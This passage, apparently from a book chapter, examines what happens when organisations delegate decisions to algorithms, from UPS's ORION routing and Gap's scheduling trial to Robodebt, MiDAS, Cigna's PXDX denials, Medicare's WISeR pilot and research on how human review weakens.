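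The act also limits how far platforms can replace people with software. When a user in the EU complains about a removal, qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not leave it to software alone. Meta says people will continue to decide appeals over disabled accounts and handle reports to the police. Such cases are a tiny fraction of the total, so keeping people on them costs little compared with what Meta would save by automating routine review.

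## Measured savings: delivery routes and work schedules

A delivery company that changes its drivers' routes can count the miles they no longer drive, and a shop that changes its staff schedule can count the hours it no longer pays for, whereas it is hard to tell how often moderation software is wrong. Managers could therefore judge routing and scheduling software by its savings without deciding whether it was intelligent, though they risk counting only the savings that are easy to measure.

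### What the program minimizes

Routing and scheduling programs are optimizers, which search through possible plans for one with a low total cost, called the objective. For a delivery route, the inputs are the addresses, the promised delivery times and the travel times between stops. The output is an order of stops that meets a set of constraints, such as visiting every customer once. *At UPS, the Algorithm Is the Driver* (Rosenbush and Stevens, 2015) reports that a driver with 120 stops could make them in about 6.7 × 10¹⁹⁸ different orders. No computer can check them all, so the program tries to find a good route quickly.

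The American parcel company UPS calls its optimizer ORION. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, set out the problem it solves. Let *x_ij* be 1 if the driver goes straight from stop *i* to stop *j*, and 0 otherwise. In slightly simplified form, ORION tries to minimize

Σ *c_ij x_ij* + Σ (*wW_k* + *t_kT_k* + *p_kP_k*).

The first sum is the cost of serving each stop and driving to the next. In the second, *W_k* is the time the driver waits at stop *k*, *T_k* is how late the delivery is, and *P_k* is how many places the stop has moved outside its usual range in the route. UPS sets a price for each of these, written *w*, *t_k* and *p_k*. The program can therefore schedule a late delivery, but doing so raises the route's total cost. UPS also raised *c_ij* for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, because both cause accidents. Anything without a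 price adds nothing to the total.

Suppose a clothes shop pays its staff $15 an hour. It needs 200 paid hours a week if it matches staffing to the number of customers expected each hour, and 210 if it gives people the same shifts every week. A program that minimizes wages picks the first schedule and saves $150 a week. But the manager then spends three extra hours a week, worth $75, repairing the schedule. An additional employee quits every ten weeks, and hiring and training a replacement costs $600, or $60 a week. The shop also loses $100 a week in profit because new staff don't know the stock. These costs total $235 a week, so the schedule with the lower wages leaves the shop $85 a week worse off.

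The program could have found the better schedule if someone had assigned a dollar cost to each shift change. If the first schedule changes 20 shifts a week and the second changes none, any cost above $7.50 per change would be enough. Unlike the warranty company in the earlier example, which neglected harm to its customers, the shop bears the whole $235 itself. It still overlooks that amount because the payroll report shows only the $150.

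### Testing ORION

Before ORION, UPS engineers drew a standard route through each area, and drivers roughly followed it, using their judgment to adjust it. The first version of ORION found cheaper routes in the laboratory, but a test team that followed them by car concluded that drivers could not use them. The routes changed from day to day, ignored how the van was loaded, and reached some businesses late in the day when they expected a morning delivery. The maps also put some customers in the wrong place. UPS stopped the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or shut the project down.

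UPS had few written rules about what made a good route, so the team spent months building routes by hand to find out. It then added a penalty for moving a stop away from its usual position, which made the routes more regular. In 2008 UPS tried the new version of ORION on a small center in York, Pennsylvania, with about 20 drivers. The center did no better overall until the team corrected the data and trained the drivers and managers. UPS then tested ORION at ten more centers. The number of drivers using it rose from 268 in 2011 to 7,150 in 2013, and UPS expected it to reach all 55,000 of its American drivers by the end of 2016.

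Many people at UPS doubted that an algorithm could improve on decades of driver experience, according to BSR's *Looking Under the Hood*. To persuade them, the team made a computer game in which managers tried to beat the program's route, and took senior executives out in vans to follow one of its routes. During the roll-out, each center had to show a set improvement for at least two weeks before the deployment team moved on.

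Holland and colleagues, who all worked for UPS, put the cost of ORION at $295 million and its total savings by December 2015 at $320 million. They expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year once every driver used it, mostly by cutting 100 million miles of driving, or about seven miles per driver per working day. Jack Levis, who managed the project, valued a cut of one mile per driver per day at $50 million a year, according to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*. At that rate, cutting seven miles would save about $350 million a year, which is consistent with the estimate by Holland and colleagues.

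A finance group with no stake in ORION verified the savings. But UPS compared each center with its own past performance rather than with similar centers randomly chosen to get ORION later, so some of the improvement may have come from the corrected maps, the training and the extra attention from managers. Part of the saving also comes from each driver doing more work. INFORMS (2016), the professional association that gave UPS an award for ORION, describes a driver who went from 110 stops a day to between 115 and 118 in the same time.

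ORION fits the competence explanation well. UPS managers doubted the software, tests changed their minds, and the company sped up the roll-out when the results beat its forecasts. Most of the gain came from better routes. UPS saved little on the cost of choosing them, since drivers had worked out their own routes on the job.

UPS looked for better routes because of cost pressure. It paid its drivers more than its competitors did, and online shopping was adding scattered stops with one package each. Cost also held back the roll-out. Preparing a single route for ORION was originally expected to take 17 working days, and the team had trouble justifying the expense until it cut the time to six, by which point it had already shown that the algorithm worked.

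### Did drivers have to follow the route?

Holland and colleagues concede that ORION misses things a person would easily notice and that some drivers can do better. UPS said it wanted drivers to use their judgment. Rosenbush and Stevens report that a driver's handheld computer showed both the ORION route and the old one, but that drivers who chose the old one had to explain why.

Drivers had mixed reactions. One told the two reporters that ORION had him do things in the morning that saved miles later in the day. Another said it saved a colleague on a rural route more than 20 miles a day but added miles to his own city routes. He also complained that its routes included more left turns and relied on him reversing, though UPS had trained him to avoid both.

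Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a dissident group within the drivers' union, described stricter enforcement. According to its *Meet ORION* (2014), UPS wanted drivers to follow the planned order 85% of the time, and managers called in those who fell short or exceeded ORION's projected mileage. TDU was campaigning against both the company and the union's leaders, so its account may not describe a typical center. TDU also noted that the union contract did not recognize ORION's targets. During negotiations for that contract, TDU's *Make UPS Deliver Less Harassment* had called for a ban on discipline based solely on data from ORION and similar systems. TDU complained that the contract still let UPS fire drivers for dishonesty on such evidence alone.

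Levis told the mapping company Esri that UPS measured its staff on what they did, which they could control, and left head office to track the dollar savings. This is fair to a driver who follows a bad route and loses time. But it gives a driver who knows a shorter route little reason to take it, if doing so counts against the 85% target. Drivers were still allowed to depart from the route, but the target and the need to explain themselves moved much of the real authority to ORION.

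### Scheduling shifts in shops

Retail scheduling software starts with a forecast. Headquarters takes a store's sales or customer numbers from the same week last year and adjusts them for trends and weather. A formula turns the forecast into hours of labor, and the program divides those hours among the staff based on when they say they can work. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) studied such a system at the clothing chain Gap, where shifts changed from day to day and week to week.

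Store managers could edit the schedule, and many did because the program ignored employees' skills. Headquarters discouraged this. Some people there attributed the complaints to "emotional scheduling", a phrase that scheduling vendors promoted. The researchers wrote in their early notes that headquarters trusted the software rather than the managers. If a store went over its hours, an email to the whole district highlighted it in red. Headquarters therefore saw every extra hour of labor but not the time managers spent fixing schedules. One manager said that writing a schedule used to take three or four hours, but took an hour and a half once shifts became stable.

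Gap agreed to test whether unstable schedules saved it money. The trial ran in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. In 19 of them, managers tried to keep shift times the same across the week and give each employee the same shifts from week to week. They also offered a core group at least 20 hours a week and let staff swap shifts through an app. Thirteen of these stores received extra staff hours, at a total cost of about $31,200. The other nine stores made only the changes Gap had just required of all its American stores, which were to publish schedules two weeks ahead and stop using on-call shifts. The software kept producing schedules throughout the trial, and managers in the 19 stores usually overrode all or part of them.

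The first report put the increase in median sales at 7%. The later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (2022), gives a smaller and probably more reliable figure of 3.3%. Stores in the program also used 1.8% less labor than stores with the usual schedules, so sales per hour of work rose by 5.1%. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* attributes the labor savings to greater effort and less lateness.

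The trial shows that a company can trust an optimizer for years while the optimizer minimizes the wrong cost. It does not show that Gap would have done better without scheduling software, because managers still started from the software's schedules. The trial also tested the whole package together, so it can't show how much each part contributed. It was small, and three of the 19 stores had helped develop the program and were not randomly assigned to it.

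Williams and colleagues found that changes in customer numbers explained only 30% of the variation in weekly hours at Gap, which had assumed that schedules had to vary because customer numbers did. Managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which changed deliveries and promotions at short notice and sent executives on visits. One manager spent 70 staff hours preparing for a visit that never happened. A better scheduling algorithm could not have prevented these disruptions, because the people who caused them did not see their cost.

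### When overriding the program pays

Gap's managers improved on their software, but overriding an optimizer can also make things worse. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car-parts retailer whose software flagged products to remove from particular stores. The retailer's merchants, who manage its product range, could overrule the software. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in some randomly chosen stores and let the merchants decide in the others.

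The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides lost money on established and declining products but made money on products whose sales were still growing, probably because the software relied on past sales, which are of little use for predicting demand for a new product, while merchants may have known that more cars would soon need the part.

In a second experiment at a spare-parts chain, merchants could change the sales forecast before the algorithm used it. Profitability rose by 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone, according to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. This result may be the opposite of the first experiment's because merchants know more about demand than about turning a forecast into stock decisions. But the two experiments involved different decisions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

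Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in the appendix to that study, explain when such a change helps. Let *ε* be the error in the algorithm's forecast and *η* the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the new error, a measure of how widely it scatters, is

var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*).

Any adjustment adds its own noise, var(*η*). It helps only if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, by enough to make cov(*ε*, *η*) less than −½ var(*η*). In the experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 units of variance and the covariance was −2,065, so the total variance fell by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,770. A merchant with useful knowledge can still make the forecast worse by reacting to too many things that don't matter.

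Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by the previous year's gross profit and found that the top fifth accounted for 97% of the gain from merchants' changes. Those changes reduced profit on products between the 10th and 40th percentiles. The chain would have done best to ask merchants about its most profitable products and leave most of the others to the algorithm. This resembles the policy of sending only uncertain claims to clerks, except that the money at stake matters as much as the algorithm's uncertainty.

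### When conditions leave the program's range

Savings measured in ordinary weeks are weak evidence of how well an optimizer will cope with a major disruption. In late December 2022 a winter storm disrupted airlines across the United States. Most recovered within a few days, but Southwest Airlines canceled almost 17,000 flights and stranded more than 2 million passengers.

Southwest used software to reassign crews after disruptions, and the software relied on current data about where the crews were. Cancellations came so fast that this data was soon out of date, and pilots and flight attendants waited for hours on the phone to report their locations. Schedulers had to match crews to flights by hand, but Southwest had far too few of them to do this fast enough for an airline of its size.

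Other airlines flew through the same storm, so the weather alone does not explain the breakdown. The software may have saved money in every other week, so it was not necessarily a bad choice. The Department of Transportation later fined Southwest $140 million. The airline upgraded its software and kept using it, much as stock exchanges kept their algorithms after the Flash Crash.

Simpler programs can fail in the same way. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing algorithms that tracked competitors' prices until a textbook cost $23 million. Anyone who saw the price would have known it was wrong, but the algorithms had no upper limit.

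### AI agents and algorithmic management

Companies have begun to give similar decisions to AI agents, which can plan and carry out several steps on their own. Walmart uses agents from Pactum AI to negotiate with many of its smaller suppliers, according to *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*. The same paper tested agents in a simulation of the beer distribution game, an exercise in which each company in a supply chain orders stock from the next. Greater autonomy was only weakly related to costs, helping companies near the factory and harming those near the customer. That difference is a reason to measure savings across the whole chain, but a simulation can't show what agents would save a real company.

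Evidence on software that manages people is broader but relies more on opinion. In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a survey of more than 6,000 managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. It found that firms in most of these countries commonly used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. Managers often said that the software improved their decisions, but some worried that accountability was unclear or that its logic was hard to follow. Their answers show that confidence in these systems is common, but they don't establish whether it came before adoption or whether decisions improved. Gap's headquarters was also confident in its scheduling software before a trial measured sales as well as hours.

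## Errors paid for by others: insurance claims and welfare debts

A shop that schedules its staff badly loses sales, even if nobody at headquarters notices. But an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money, as does a welfare agency that collects a debt nobody owes, unless the person affected wins it back. Because the organization gains from its mistake in these cases, its share of the harm (*s* in the warranty example) can be negative.

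### Robodebt

Australia pays many welfare benefits every two weeks and reduces them if the recipient earned money in that fortnight. To check for an old overpayment, the government needs the person's earnings for each fortnight, which means finding old payslips or asking employers. The Department of Human Services adopted a method that needed only figures the government already had. Its debt scheme, known as Robodebt, took a person's earnings from tax office records, spread them evenly over the period and compared the result with the income the person had reported. The scheme was used to check for overpayments as far back as 2010–11 and relied heavily on this "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator.

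Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she claims a benefit of $500 and correctly reports that she earns nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight. Averaging her pay over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, which would cut her benefit to $75. The program therefore calculates that the government overpaid her by $425 thirteen times, or $5,525 in total, although she owes nothing. Averaging is exactly right for someone with the same pay all year, but it is least reliable for people who move in and out of work, who are also the most likely to need unemployment benefits.

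A royal commission, which is a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, investigated the scheme under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. In her preface, published in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" and was struck by how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Those savings were largely imaginary, and the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which outlines its report, refers to the "unreality" of the projections and lists costs that offset the savings, including outside experts, inquiries, canceled debts and a class action.

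The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). In 2020, five years after the scheme began, it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement. This moved much of the financial cost back to the government, but money could not make up for all of the harm. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Holmes advised against a further compensation scheme because it would be too complex, and recommended higher welfare payments instead, according to SBS.

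The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals also repeatedly rejected averaging, but when the department lost an appeal, it lost only that one debt and kept using the method for everyone else. The department stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, the same year a court found the scheme unlawful.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided who qualified for unemployment benefits and which recipients had committed fraud. From late 2013 to mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state fined people, took money from their wages and kept their tax refunds.

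When the state later reviewed some of these cases, it found that the system had been wrong in 93% of them. This figure did not come from the Auditor General's April 2016 audit, which criticized how badly the agency explained its accusations (FOX 17, 2016). It also applies only to cases that the computer decided (Associated Press, 2017). Other groups of cases had lower error rates. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it was working through about 28,000 fraud cases and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year.

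In July 2017 the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The next month the agency announced the results for more than 62,000 fraud penalties that people had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR (2017). A count of successful appeals would not have included any of these mistakes. Someone who has lost a job and faces a fraud charge may have neither the money nor the confidence to fight it.

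In the fall of 2015 the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings, but it kept the system. In December 2023 it was still planning to replace technology that Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) called "antiquated". The cost explanation predicts that organizations will patch a system after its errors come to light, but MiDAS also handled ordinary claims, and no state can switch off its benefits system overnight.

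### Cigna and UnitedHealth

American health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2% of them, according to PBS. An insurer therefore rarely has to defend a denial, whether a doctor or a program made it.

The insurer Cigna built a system called PXDX that compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If they do not match, a Cigna doctor can reject the claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Internal records that ProPublica obtained with The Capitol Forum show that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month. A former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

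If a doctor costs $150 an hour, spending 1.2 seconds on a denial costs five cents, while reading the file for five minutes would cost $12.50. Over 300,000 denials, the difference is about $3.7 million. Cigna also keeps what it would have paid on valid claims that patients do not pursue after a denial.

These records do not show how many denials were wrong. A congressional committee that questioned Cigna pointed to its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the government's insurance for older people. ProPublica later reported that members of those plans appealed about one in five refusals of treatment requests and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded, so about 16% of all the refusals were overturned on appeal. But these were requests for approval before treatment rather than PXDX denials, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

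Two members sued Cigna in California after it refused to pay for an ultrasound and a vitamin D test. According to HealthLeaders, they allege that PXDX let Cigna avoid the individual review by a doctor that the law requires. Cigna says it uses the technology to check that standard, low-cost procedures are coded correctly, The Hospitalist reports. Software may well be good at that. If so, a doctor who opened every file would change few outcomes, and speed alone would be weak evidence about accuracy.

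The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns larger bills. The families of two patients who had died sued in 2023 over nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. They allege that the program overrode doctors' judgment and led UnitedHealth to stop paying for post-hospital care too early, leaving families to pay for it (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It has said that the tool helps caregivers plan for a patient's needs, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan.

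SCHUFA made much the same argument about its credit scores. Here too, the answer depends on what happened after the program produced its estimate. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed claims for breach of contract, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). According to Chipman and Graham's *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026), the plan documents said that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs therefore have to show who actually made the decisions, and no court has yet found that nH Predict made them.

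### Paying reviewers from the savings

The original, government-run version of Medicare pays for most procedures without requiring advance approval. Regional contractors process the claims and manually review less than 1% of them. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR, for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. The pilot runs in six states and covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections into the spine. Doctors can ask a technology company for approval beforehand, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The companies may use AI in these reviews.

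GAO, Congress's audit agency, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Notice* (2026) that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. The regional contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they have to follow the companies' findings. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees CMS, told GAO that the pilot changes no coverage rules and that its voluntary models do not alter anyone's rights. GAO answered that participation was voluntary for the companies but not for the doctors.

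WISeR gives authority to companies rather than directly to algorithms. CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, so the software's authority again depends on how often people overrule it.

The companies' pay depends on refusals. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation. If Medicare spends an average of *B* on a treatment in the area, and denied a fraction *d* of claims for it in 2025, the company earns

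0.25 × *B* × (1 − *d*) × *m*

for each refusal of a treatment request that stands. The multiplier *m* is 1 for a company with a high quality score, 0.95 for a middling score and 0.9 for the worst. With a $4,000 treatment and a past denial rate of 5%, a refusal earns $950, or $855 for a company with the worst score. An approval earns nothing.

A company loses the payment if the doctor successfully resubmits the request within 120 days or wins a later appeal. It also pays for handling resubmissions and gets paid only once for each patient and treatment. These terms make wrongful refusals less profitable, but only when somebody contests them. Even if doctors and patients got two out of three wrongful refusals overturned, each refusal would still bring in about $317 on average, before handling costs. Audits are probably a stronger deterrent than the quality score. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*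 says that the agency can withhold payment from a company or remove it from the pilot. Losing years of revenue would outweigh the gain from a few wrongful refusals.

The first study of WISeR, by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, appeared in October. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that in the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% compared with other states, and the other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data included patients without Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger. The study cannot determine whether patients needed the care they went without, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Some of the drop may have come from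 doctors who found it too much trouble to request authorization.

In Texas, the company approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to a Washington Post report cited by Georgetown University's Center on Health Insurance Reforms in *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. More than half of the requests that failed at first were approved after review, which suggests that the physicians did more than confirm the first answer and that this answer was often wrong or based on incomplete paperwork. In Washington State, Virtix Health refused more requests than it approved in its first three months, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit. A high refusal rate does not prove error, because CMS chose procedures it considered prone to waste.

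The delays are better documented. In February, CMS told the New Jersey company, Genzeon, that 459 cases were still awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, despite a three-day limit for first decisions, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Arizona's contractor, Zyter, blamed a rushed start and technical faults that it said had not affected clinical review. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. CMS later made Virtix submit a plan to correct its missed deadlines, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

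A delay means more waiting and pain for the patient, but under the payment formula the company loses at most a tenth of its fee unless CMS steps in. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal of the pilot. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026.

### What the decision-makers knew

The documents only partly support the conclusion that these organizations knew their systems were inaccurate and used them anyway because other people paid for the errors. The support is strongest for Robodebt.

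A departmental minute from June 2014 set out Robodebt's essential features without identifying the law as an obstacle, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. That November the Department of Social Services, a separate department, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to Human Services at the time, so the scheme's designers may have started without it. Ignorance of the legal problem is much harder to believe later on, given the tribunal decisions and the commission's finding of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

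Knowing that the scheme was unlawful was close to knowing that its answers were wrong, because averaging cannot show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. Even so, some officials seem to have believed the results of a method they had not tested. Later internal legal advice apparently assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report income. Holmes called this "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage that Self Employed Australia reproduces.

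In Michigan, the promise to double-check fraud findings suggests that the agency had doubts by the fall of 2015, more than a year before the 93% figure came out. The reviews and audits show how the system performed, but not what officials expected when they switched it on in 2013.

Cigna's records show that the company knew how quickly its doctors were deciding, but they contain no error rate. A former executive who helped conceive PXDX wondered whether such fast denials were legal and said that Cigna's lawyers approved the idea, according to Vitori Health, a health-plan company that criticizes the practice. UnitedHealth's internal documents may reveal more. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a broad set of them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The parties were still preparing expert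 evidence that fall.

The WISeR records contain the clearest warning before a launch. About a month beforehand, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that it had not fully tested its software, which still lacked some functions. CMS kept to its schedule, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. CMS therefore gave the company authority before anyone had shown that its system worked, although Medicare, not patients, would pay for mistaken approvals. In support of the general idea, CMS pointed to private Medicare plans that already used AI for such reviews and, in the Federal Register (2025), to evidence that earlier approval requirements had reduced spending. But refusing treatments reduces spending whether they are useless or necessary, so this evidence does not show that the refusals were correct.

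All of these cases became public because something went wrong or somebody sued, so they cannot be used to estimate how often organizations delegate without regard to accuracy. The fact that others paid also does not explain every error, since at least one agency made errors at its own expense. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a later audit found that Michigan's unemployment agency had set fraud penalties too low about half the time and may have missed $840 million, partly because it had programmed its fraud software incorrectly.

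## How human review weakens after the handover

Organizations that use algorithms for serious decisions usually say that people review the results. Cigna's doctors, for example, were allowed to open a patient's file before signing a denial. Reviewers can keep this formal authority for years while the algorithm comes to determine the decisions in practice, often without any manager choosing that arrangement.

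### From three minutes to ten seconds

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 applications a day, and an employee needs three minutes to read and decide each one. That is 500 hours of work, which takes 63 people working eight hours a day. The agency then installs software that proposes a decision on every application, and asks the staff to check each proposal. Reading the whole application still takes three minutes, but glancing at the proposal and clicking to accept it takes ten seconds, so four people working that way can get through the day's cases.

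In an eight-hour day, an employee who takes three minutes per case finishes 160, while one who takes ten seconds finishes 2,880. If overriding the software requires a ten-minute written explanation, an employee who spends three minutes reading each file and rejects one proposal in 20 finishes about 137. An agency that judges its staff by the number of cases they finish will rank her last, because its figures do not include the mistakes she prevented.

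Managers will notice that most of the staff accept nearly every proposal and finish early. They may then cut jobs or stop replacing people who leave. Once only four reviewers remain, they cannot review every application carefully. At three minutes per application, they could read 640 of the day's 10,000. If the software gets 5% of cases wrong, it makes 500 mistakes a day, and reviewers choosing files at random would come across about 32 of them. Their job descriptions may not have changed, and they can still reject any proposal.

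### How a recommendation becomes the default

Reviewers may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. In Kentucky, judges decide whether defendants must pay money bail to stay out of jail before trial. The state has scored defendants' risk since 1976, and in 2011 judges saw whether each defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. That June, the legislature recommended no money bail for anyone with a low or moderate score. Such defendants made up 90% of cases in the preceding months, but judges had released only 32% of them without money bail, according to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*

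The economist Alex Albright compared defendants who scored 13 points, the top of the moderate range, with those who scored 14, the bottom of the high range. After the law passed, judges became more lenient toward defendants just below the cutoff but not toward those just above it. McKay puts the increase in lenient decisions at 50%, while Albright's abstract gives 30–40% for marginal cases. Judges had the same information about defendants as before. Albright attributes the change to the legislature now sharing the blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

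Elections seem to affect judges in a similar way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterward, and the rate of defendant misconduct hardly changed. The judges' opinion of the algorithm probably did not change with the election.

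Following a recommendation is not necessarily a mistake. Kentucky's legislature wanted to reduce the cost of jailing people before trial, and its recommendation moved judges toward that goal. But whoever sets the recommendation gains some authority over cases that judges still formally decide.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine the evidence less independently. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error it can cause. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the system gave no warning, and commission errors when they follow its advice despite evidence against it. A benefits clerk makes an omission error if she overlooks a fraudulent application that the software did not flag, and a commission error if she follows its advice to refuse an applicant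 whose payslips contradict it.

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click a button. The documents that call for meaningful involvement set a higher standard, under which reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

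Green found little evidence that people can reliably oversee algorithms. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Oversight is also inherently difficult because an organization may adopt an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, then ask the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes.

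The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow an AI system's advice whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that including a person in the decision is unlikely, on its own, to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

Some of the research that Green reviewed used laypeople or simulated cases. Studies of professionals are more informative, and they suggest that inattention alone does not explain why human review weakens.

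### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each choose candidates with strong math skills from 44 job applications. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's math, so he knew which candidates had strong skills. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. He told them how accurate their system was, gave them feedback on the first 12 applications and measured their performance on the other 32.

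Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application, about as long as those with the 85% accurate system. Those with the 75% accurate system spent roughly ten seconds more. Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the better system were "falling asleep at the wheel", as Athey and colleagues had predicted.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, about 74.4% with the 85% system and about 75.4% with the 75% system. The one-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The group with the worse system did better on a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but that result was borderline (p = 0.05). Dell'Acqua planned both measures before the experiment began.

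Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85%-accurate system would have matched its accuracy if they had accepted every recommendation, but they lost more than ten percentage points by overruling it. He also notes that one group read that its system had performed "very well" and the other only "well", so the wording may have affected how hard they worked.

Dell'Acqua's model makes the value of attention look greater than it was in his experiment. In the model, a reviewer checks a case only if the AI leaves enough doubt to justify the effort, and checking always leads to the right answer. But the recruiters in the experiment were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they worked alone. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people work harder when they expect mistakes, but not that an employer should buy less accurate software.

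### Judges who overruled the algorithm

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city often overrode their algorithm. Between October 2016 and March 2020, they rejected 12% of its recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined whether these overrides helped. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they estimated this using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, because otherwise a lenient judge might have looked unskilled for releasing more people.

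On average, defendants missed court or were arrested again 2.4 percentage points more often under the judges' decisions than they would have under the algorithm's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm and seemed to make better use of information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health, drug use and ability to pay. Weaker judges became harsher after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had committed a serious violent offense while awaiting trial.

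Counting overrides can therefore show who decides, but not whether the review is good. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that people aren't really involved. But pressing most of these judges to disagree more often would probably have made their decisions worse. A city that knew these results could reasonably restrict overrides to improve accuracy, so cost pressure is not the only reason to weaken human review.

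### When review improved decisions

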